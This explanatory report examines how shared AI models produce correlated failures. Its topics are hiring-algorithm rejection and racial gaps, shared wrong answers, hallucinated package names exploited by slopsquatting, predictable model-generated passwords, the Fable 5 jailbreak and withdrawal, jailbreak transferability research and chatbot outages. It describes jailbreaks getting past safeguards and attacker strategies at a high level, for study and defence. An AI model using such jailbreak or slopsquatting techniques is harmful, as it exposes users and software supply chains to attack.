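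No one failed with every model. The person with the fewest recommendations still got them from 52 models, or about 11%.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each applicant, they took the models that had assessed that person and added every model that had at least one applicant in common with those. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set to see how many applications it would take to get at least one recommendation. The rate of systemic rejection first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

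This result falls between the two extremes in Peng and Garg's theory, in which extra applications help a lot if firms use varied algorithms and not at all if they share one. Poor choice of jobs is now less likely to explain the whole pattern, but the result doesn't distinguish weak candidates from people the games misjudge.

The figure of 25 is an average, and the number varies widely between people. Someone recommended by only 52 of the 495 models would have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendations from 25 models picked at random, and would need about 60 models to bring that chance below 0.1%. In the real data, only about 1,400 people applied to ten or more positions through pymetrics. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a human recruiter, so the number needed to get an interview is higher.

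### Racial disparities hidden by the average

American regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to spot possible discrimination. They look for groups selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, if the gap is statistically significant. Researchers at pymetrics had pooled all its positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data, in which the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants.

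An employer fills one position at a time, but racial gaps in different positions can cancel out when a vendor's results are pooled. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a vendor that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. If the vendor recommends 70% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants for the warehouse job, and 45% and 60% for the finance job, the pooled rates are 57.5% and 60%, which look fine. For the finance job alone, the Black rate is only 75% of the white rate.

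When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data fell below the standard for Black applicants and 5.3% did for Asian applicants. These positions were often popular, receiving 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group for each of these positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. The true number may be higher, since about 60% of applicants did not report their race.

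A result below the four-fifths threshold can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The cause is also uncertain. Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the paper contains no causal evidence. She guessed that behaviour in the games stands in for race. Willingness to take risks, for instance, may depend on whether someone has ever gone without a meal. She also noted that the models learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. The vendor tries to remove bias from each model during training, but this evidently did not prevent disparities among the people who later applied. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

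An employer that had collected data on race could have found a racial gap in one of its positions by checking its own records. An audit that pools everything into one average could miss such a gap and would also miss systemic rejection. Official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to allow this kind of pooling.

### Screening with language models

Game-based tests from one vendor may be a poor guide to other kinds of screening. Employers increasingly use language models to read CVs, and the pymetrics models were not language models. The best evidence on language models so far comes from simulations. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open-weight models from ten developers a job advert and two fictitious candidates, and asked which candidate to invite for an interview. They covered 76 occupations and made eight versions of one candidate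 in each pair, with the same qualifications but different apparent race, sex and age.

Post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, raised the share of candidates whom the models consistently rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. It also made the models better at matching candidates' skills to the job. Since a model choosing between two people should usually reject the weaker one, much of this increase probably reflects agreement about qualifications.

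Every demographic group had the same qualifications, however, so qualifications cannot explain the differences between groups. After post-training, the rate of consistent rejection ranged from 12.2% for the least affected group to 21.7% for the most affected, mainly because of age. Eight of the ten models had become less favourable to older applicants. Employers who chose models from different developers to avoid sharing a vendor could therefore still reject the same older candidates.

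## Different models that give the same wrong answers

An organisation can try to avoid a monoculture by choosing a different model from everyone else. This helps, but often less than expected, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap is surprising. In software, the overlap is dangerous whatever its cause, because an attacker can exploit a mistake that many models repeat.

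### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face:

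| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Average agreement observed | 60% | 42.3% |
| Pairs of models above the random level | 97.5% | 100% |

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that each picked one at random would match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so random matches are rarer.

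Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two Meta models, one of which is apparently the other with image input added, did so on 97% of such questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A deployer that chose Writer's model to be independent of Google's would have gained almost no protection from shared errors.

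When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both got a question wrong, their rate of giving the same wrong answer was 6.6 percentage points higher if they came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues estimate that two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Organisations that each pick one of the best models available may therefore end up with more similar errors than organisations that pick mediocre ones.

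Using different models can still help a lot. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate CVs, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms share one model, 75% of applicants get no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms decide independently. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20%, though some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job. In another simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, firms made the best hires when they used the latest models, which were more alike than randomly chosen ones but also more accurate.

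### Hard questions and tempting answers

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model that errs on any Helm question has a 75% chance of choosing one tempting option and a 12.5% chance of choosing each of the other two. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), which is almost exactly the observed average. Tempting answers alone would not explain why models from the same company agree more than others do.

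A similar problem affects studies that count how often models fail on the same questions. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their results. Hard questions alone could produce figures like these, just as hard days can make unrelated deployers fail together. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, and their errors are independent once the difficulty of each question is known:

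| | Questions | Each model's error rate | Errors per model | Expected joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 20 | 80% | 16 | 12.8 |
| All | 100 | 20% | 20 | 13 |

Suppose two models each fail on 20% of the same 100 questions, and both fail on 13 of them. If their errors were independent, the expected number of joint errors would be 4 (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). The correlation between the two models' results would be 0.56.

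Jo and colleagues made this objection to Kim's results after reanalysing data from the same two leaderboards. They borrowed a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model $j$ is right on item $i$ is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option also counts as difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared when measured against this baseline.

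But the analyst has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. Suppose the only two models in a dataset are exact copies that fail on the same 20 questions out of 100. The analyst would conclude that 20 questions are nearly impossible and 80 are trivial. Two independent models would then be expected to share about 20 errors, as the copies do, so the copies would look independent. Jo and colleagues found something like this in the Helm data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared as they added models from other developers. They could not tell whether the models on Helm are largely independent once difficulty is taken into account, or so similar that their shared mistakes look like difficulty.

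The choice of baseline matters a lot for working out whether similar training caused the errors, but much less for a hospital that uses one model to check another. In the example above, the second model is also wrong on 13 of the 20 cases the first model gets wrong, whatever the reason. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

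### Models fine-tuned from the same base

There is little direct evidence on how often products built on the same base model fail together, though one might expect them to share even more errors than different models do. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) fine-tuned a range of image and language models, each for several tasks. A base model that did well on one image task generally did well on the others. For language models, error rates on two financial tasks and one task about emotions rose and fell together, but error rates on sorting news by topic followed them less closely.

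A weak base model can therefore make many products worse. But these correlations compare average error rates, which do not show whether the products fail on the same days or for the same users. The experiments were also small, with 500 test images per dataset and about eight base models of each kind. The comparison of two Meta models in Kim's data is more relevant because both answered the same questions, but it covers only one pair. Bommasani and colleagues found that much also depends on how deployers adapt the model.

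Deployers that start from different base models can also end up with similar errors. When Li and colleagues trained eight different language models on the same financial news data, the models' errors were widely correlated. The shared training data may have caused this, or some sentences may be hard for any model to classify.

### Forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether models also share errors when forecasting events. Three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At a correlation of 0.77,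 averaging three equally good forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

This correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. If two people each picked random numbers between 40% and 60% without reading the questions, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research. A fairer comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

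Spiro found no clear sign that these errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts. But both the models' forecasts and the crowd's later ones were closer to what eventually happened than the crowd's earlier forecasts, and once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining effect was indistinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. It also used the crowd's first forecasts after 1 February 2023, when few people could have been relying on chatbots for forecasting and none of the three models existed.

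Before ChatGPT, human errors already varied across topics much as the models' errors do (correlation 0.87). Models may have learned these biases from human writing, in which case asking a model would be a poor way to check one's own judgement. However, the correlation could easily be a coincidence because it covers only five topics.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When language models write code, they sometimes name packages that do not exist. Anyone can upload a package, so an attacker can publish malicious code under one of these invented names. The next programmer or AI agent to follow the model's suggestion then installs that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

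Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's GPT models, the only commercial ones in the test, and 21.7% for open-source models.

Many of these names recur when the same prompt is run again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

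An invented package name is far more useful to an attacker if it recurs. Suppose a coding assistant answers a million requests, and 10,000 of its answers each name one package that does not exist. If no invented name ever recurs, an attacker gains nothing by registering the names already seen. But if half of those answers draw on the same 50 names, an attacker can discover many of them by asking the assistant ordinary questions, and registering all 50 would make 5,000 answers point to the attacker's packages. The rate of invented names is 1% in both cases, so a pre-release evaluation that measured only the rate would miss the difference. Repetition also helps defenders, because a registry can block names that models keep inventing.

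In Spracklen and colleagues' data, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, which suggests that using a different model helps. But this figure counts a name that appears once the same as one that appears hundreds of times.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen's prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, and DeepSeek's downloadable model was no longer much worse than the others. The models invented 2,282 distinct names, of which 104 were invented by all five. Those 104 are under 5% of the distinct names, but Churilov's counts imply that they account for about 42% of all the times a model named a nonexistent package. An earlier version of the paper reported 127 shared names, partly because Churilov had miscounted some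 correct code.

About half of the 104 names are one character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from public text, or that they apply naming conventions too broadly. Under Jo and colleagues' baseline, some of this overlap might count as a result of difficulty rather than monoculture, but either way, a single malicious package could reach users of all five models, much as a single jailbreak can work in many products. Attackers could not register every name, because four belong to a namespace that outsiders cannot use and PyPI blocks some others.

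Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models had an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python. Giving them retrieved information before they answered cut the rate to 11.5%.

Checking that a package exists does not show that it is safe, because an attacker may have published it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 179 suspicious package recommendations from coding models that run on a user's own computer. About half the names were already on PyPI. Some were lookalikes of well-known packages, though at least one seems to have been a legitimate project.

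### Have attackers used the invented names?

In early 2024, the researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded a harmless package called huggingface-cli, a name that models had repeatedly invented. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The security company Aikido says Alibaba had copied the mistaken installation command into the public instructions for one of its projects.

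In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found another invented package name, react-codeshift, apparently a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) traces it to one batch of AI-written instructions for AI agents, which no human had reviewed. The name spread to 237 code repositories as other developers copied the project that contained the instructions, without each model having to generate the name again. Agents were still trying to install the package every day when Eriksen registered the name to keep attackers from using it.

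Actual attacks seem to be much rarer than the opportunities for them. Churilov found that within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. At least one of those packages contained malware, and others may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov also accidentally left the list of shared names online for six months. If attackers were watching for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often, but the registration rate was about 1% for both published and unpublished names. Only a large increase, to roughly 10%, would have been reliably detectable. The result is mildly reassuring, but attackers can also make their own list, and Churilov puts the cost of a similar set of model queries at about $1,160.

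### Passwords that only look random

The same problem can occur within a single model, as when it generates passwords. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, in separate conversations. It got only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. A language model picks likely continuations, but a good password has to be hard to predict.

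Security specialists measure a password's strength in bits, where $n$ bits means about $2^n$ guesses. Sixteen characters chosen at random would have about 98 bits. Irregular estimated the strength of Claude's passwords at 27 bits, or about 134 million guesses. An ordinary computer can make that many guesses in seconds if the attacker has stolen a weakly protected password file. The 27-bit estimate overstates the protection, because an attacker who tried Claude's most common password first would have succeeded in 36% of these conversations.

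GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also produced predictable passwords, but each had its own patterns. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's began with "v", while 41 of Gemini's 50 began with "K" or "k". Choosing a less common model might protect someone from an attacker who tries only the passwords Claude produces most often, but not from one who knows which model that person used. A proper random number generator is the better remedy, and coding agents can run one but do not always do so. Some ran one when told to "generate" a password but made up the password themselves when told to "suggest" one.

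The test was small, with 50 runs per model and one main prompt, but a password that appears 18 times in 50 is hard to attribute to chance. Irregular also found dozens of examples on the code-sharing site GitHub that matched typical model patterns, though it reported no break-ins. The OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026) lists the finding in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards.

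A company that checked only one of these passwords would probably have approved it. Popular strength checkers rated a password from Claude at about 100 bits, and one estimated that it would take centuries to crack. The weakness became obvious only when the researchers compared passwords from separate conversations.

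## The Fable 5 withdrawal and jailbreaks that work in many products

A jailbreak that works in one product may work in every other product built on the same base model. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models, apparently because of a jailbreak, and all of Anthropic's customers lost access to them. The withdrawal was more disruptive than the jailbreak, which caused no known harm.

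### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards, went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

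Amazon researchers soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After the government learned of their report, it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The Commerce Department issued the order under its national security export controls, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

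The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow as soon as possible.

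### Why the government acted

Accounts differ on why the government ordered the suspension. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details, and Anthropic understood the jailbreak to be the reason. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes the order to Fable 5's cyber capabilities.

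Both explanations are plausible. Concern about capabilities would explain why the order singled out foreigners and also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards to bypass. But the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release and presumably knew roughly what the model could do, so the jailbreak better explains why the government acted on 12 June and not earlier.

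Some people may also suspect a political motive, because in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute may have made officials less trusting, but it involved a different department, and the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions within three weeks.

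Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that it was wrong to recall a widely available product over a narrow jailbreak, and that the same standard would halt almost every new model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

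Nearly all the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look minor. In its 12 June statement, the company mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The exploit code did not appear until its 30 June account. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

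The government's caution is easier to understand given what it knew on 12 June. Only safeguards separated the public model from the restricted one, so anyone who got past all of them would have had something close to Mythos 5. Three days after release, nobody could rule out that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one.

### What a three-day-old model can show

The withdrawal is a clear case of common exposure. Every deployer lost Fable 5 on the same evening because of one letter, though none of them had done anything wrong. Even thorough testing that found no faults would not have protected a deployer. Products with no substitute model all failed together, as they would in a complete technical outage.

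But the case is weak evidence about the risks of long use. Few companies could have rebuilt their products around Fable 5 in three days, and most could presumably return to the model they had used the week before. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure probably counts everyone who could have used it, and it doesn't show how many products stopped working. A withdrawal after a year would probably do far more damage, because by then customers would have adapted their products to the model and Anthropic might have retired its predecessors.

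A few researchers at one company found the jailbreak, so finding it did not require millions of users either. Others might have found it before release. Anthropic, two governments and several private organisations had already spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. Wide release still greatly extends the search. If a model has ten million users and one in a thousand spends an hour trying to get past its safeguards, that adds 10,000 hours of testing, and not all of those people will report what they find.

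### Why safeguards fail together

A hosted model usually has at least two kinds of safeguard. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. If a bank's chatbot and a school's tutoring app use the same hosted model, they will often share both safeguards.

A model's refusals depend on its representations, the internal patterns of numbers into which it converts text. Two products that run the same weights represent the same text in the same way, so an input that the model fails to recognise as dangerous in one product may also get through in the other. The same input does not always work in both, because deployers add their own instructions and filters, and some products accept only a narrow range of inputs. For example, an appointment form that takes only a name and a date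 limits what an attacker can enter.

Sharing safeguards also makes attacks cheaper. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the cost of reliably getting each of four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300 each. If 1,000 products relied on the same safeguards as one of these two models, an attacker could break them all for under $300. If each product had its own safeguards that cost $300 to break, the total would be $300,000.

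However, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before release, which few deployers could afford to do for their own products. For most small companies, a strong shared safeguard is probably safer than a weak one of their own, even though more products fail if someone breaks the shared one.

The damage also depends on how much a jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's finding fell within this safety margin. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks help with a wide range of harmful tasks. Nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic expected some safeguards in the industry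 to eventually fail this way.

### Which jailbreaks transfer to other models

Choosing a different model protects only partly against jailbreaks, because some work on several models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested what makes a jailbreak more likely to do so. They ran each of the 10,329 jailbreak attempts in a public collection ten times on each of 20 downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. An automated judge scored every response from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

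The jailbreak's strength on that model is the average of the ten scores, and its success is the highest score. If one response scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, the strength is 0.09 but the success is 0.9. Success matters more when an attacker can try again.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of all such links in the two models, their similarity is

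$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

The similarity of two models is the number of links they share divided by the number found in either model. If the two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for each prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

A jailbreak's strength on one model and how similar that model was to a second one together predicted whether the jailbreak would also work there. For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how often a jailbreak that worked on the second model had been stronger on the first than one that failed on the second. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models, but ranged from good to poor for less similar pairs. The link with similarity was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

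This measures how well ranking the jailbreaks by strength predicts which ones transfer, not how many do. The prediction would be perfect even if only ten of the 10,329 attempts worked on the second model, as long as they were the ten strongest on the first.

In a second, more direct test, Angell and colleagues made three pairs of models from different families more alike. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that shared neighbours per prompt rose from about 44 to 59. Strong jailbreaks then transferred more successfully in all three pairs, so similarity seems to be at least part of the reason they transfer.

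The same reasoning applies within a model family, since fine-tuned models tend to inherit their base model's weaknesses. Successive versions can also share weaknesses. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged (*Security Stress Test*, 2026).

Angell's results probably overstate the risk for hosted products with good classifiers, because the experiments tested the models without any outside filter. Angell and colleagues recommend such filters partly for this reason and partly because a developer can upgrade a filter without retraining the model. But if many products use the same filter, a way to bypass it becomes another weakness they share.

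### Repairing hosted and downloaded models

Anthropic fixed the Amazon jailbreak with a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It installed the classifier centrally, so deployers did not have to update anything. If the misses were random, someone who tried 100 times would still have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. A developer that hosts its model can also look for repeated attempts, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose.

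The side effects of a central fix also reach everyone. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers them instead. So a software company whose staff had never tried to misuse Fable 5 could find it less useful when it returned.

When a model's weights have been downloaded, each deployer has to install the corrected version itself, and any deployer that fine-tuned the old version has to fine-tune again. Updating may protect a deployer's product from outsiders, but an attacker can keep the old copy and misuse it on their own computer.

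The control that lets a provider repair a hosted model centrally also made the June withdrawal possible. If Fable 5 had been downloadable, deployers' existing copies would have kept working after 12 June, and so would the jailbreak. Deployers therefore have reason to weigh the risk of losing access to a hosted model against the risk of slow repairs to downloaded weights.

Even a developer that controls access to its model may not fix a known jailbreak. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through hosted access, where DeepSeek could have blocked a jailbreak that was already public. Low-skill attackers got past the safeguards in 98–100% of tests in every dangerous area FAR.AI examined.

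A jailbreak that works on models from several developers is even harder to fix, because each developer has to learn of it and fix its own models. According to AI Frontiers, researchers often have no clear way to report such a jailbreak and have to rely on personal contacts. After the June order, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks that also lets researchers warn other affected companies. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is much more closed. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risks.

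### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The June dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone withdraws a model. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

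The number of products exposed is not one of these three criteria, unless "scope" includes it. That seems unlikely, since the closest criterion in a draft that Anthropic published in July is about the range of attacks a jailbreak helps with. Anthropic's draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

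- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would presumably get this rating, however many products it worked in. Raters can raise a level, for instance if the jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. The first reason considers how widely the software under attack is used, not how many AI products the jailbreak works in.

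Leaving out the number of products is reasonable for some harms, since a criminal who wants help with malware needs only one product that will give it. The number matters more for fixing the jailbreak, especially if the products run on downloaded copies or on models from several developers. A user whom one company has banned also has more places to go if the jailbreak works in many products.

Raters also need to be careful about what they count as an attacker's existing tools. Suppose one jailbreak works on five leading models. If raters assess it on each model in turn and count the jailbroken versions of the other four as existing tools, it seems to add nothing, and its rating falls because it works so widely. Raters should compare the jailbreak with what the five models would do without it.

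A jailbreak's rating under Anthropic's draft can change over time, but the draft's main example is of a rating that falls. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. None of the draft's four scores would rise merely because the number of products built on the model grew from ten to 10,000.

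## The overlapping chatbot outages of September 2026

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could turn to another developer. On the morning of 3 September, switching was much harder, because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI) all failed within 90 minutes of each other. Claude and Grok probably failed for the same reason. ChatGPT's failure was more likely a coincidence, though users arriving from the other two may have made it worse.

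### The morning of 3 September

The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California. Most come from the companies' status pages and statements, as given in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Pulsetic's copy of Anthropic's log, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The Gemini times come from the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), and Google has not confirmed them.

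| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and through its API |
| 13:41 | Anthropic reports that it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | A routing error cuts some users off from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 14:45–15:15 | Users report trouble with Gemini |
| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
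| 15:25 | Only two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still have problems |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 17:07 | Grok recovers |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes, which matches the period from 14:43 to 16:16. The worst part may have been shorter, since OpenAI had fixed the routing error by 15:17 and most Claude models had recovered by 15:25. However, Xinhua also reported a second period of errors at OpenAI.

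Gemini probably kept working for most people. CircleID reported that Google's cloud status history shows no incident that day. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) describes hundreds of complaints about Gemini on the outage-tracking site Downdetector, but it also quotes a user who joked that a Gemini model was the only coding model left. The reported trouble lasted almost exactly as long as ChatGPT's routing error. Perhaps ChatGPT's users moved to Gemini and slowed it down, or perhaps people who had heard about the other outages were quicker to report a slow reply.

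### What deployers lost and what still worked

Claude's API failed along with its website, so products built on the affected models had problems too. Anthropic listed recent versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus as affected, but not its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026) also reported that Haiku seemed unaffected. Some deployers could therefore have kept their products running on a weaker model from the same developer. Features that used Grok got worse in Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers.

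OpenAI named ChatGPT and Codex in its incident but not its API, so many products built on its models may have kept working. The evidence is mixed, because Duke University's IT office also warned its users about other applications that rely on OpenAI's models. The office's notice, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), also shows that a deployer's incident can outlast the developer's, since Duke closed its incident at 18:33, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI closed its own.

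News reports put no figure on the losses. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, listed lost revenue, delayed decisions and broken service agreements in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Downtime can cause all of these, but nobody measured them that day. The harm was probably modest, and Monitor remarked that the world had, surprisingly, not stopped.

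### Could it have been a coincidence?

Outages at AI companies are common enough that some will overlap by chance. IsDown's *AI systems status report January 2026* (2026) counted 24 incidents at Anthropic that month, totaling about 88.8 hours, and 14 at OpenAI, totaling about 44.8 hours. If the two companies' incidents were independent, they would have overlapped for about five hours that month.

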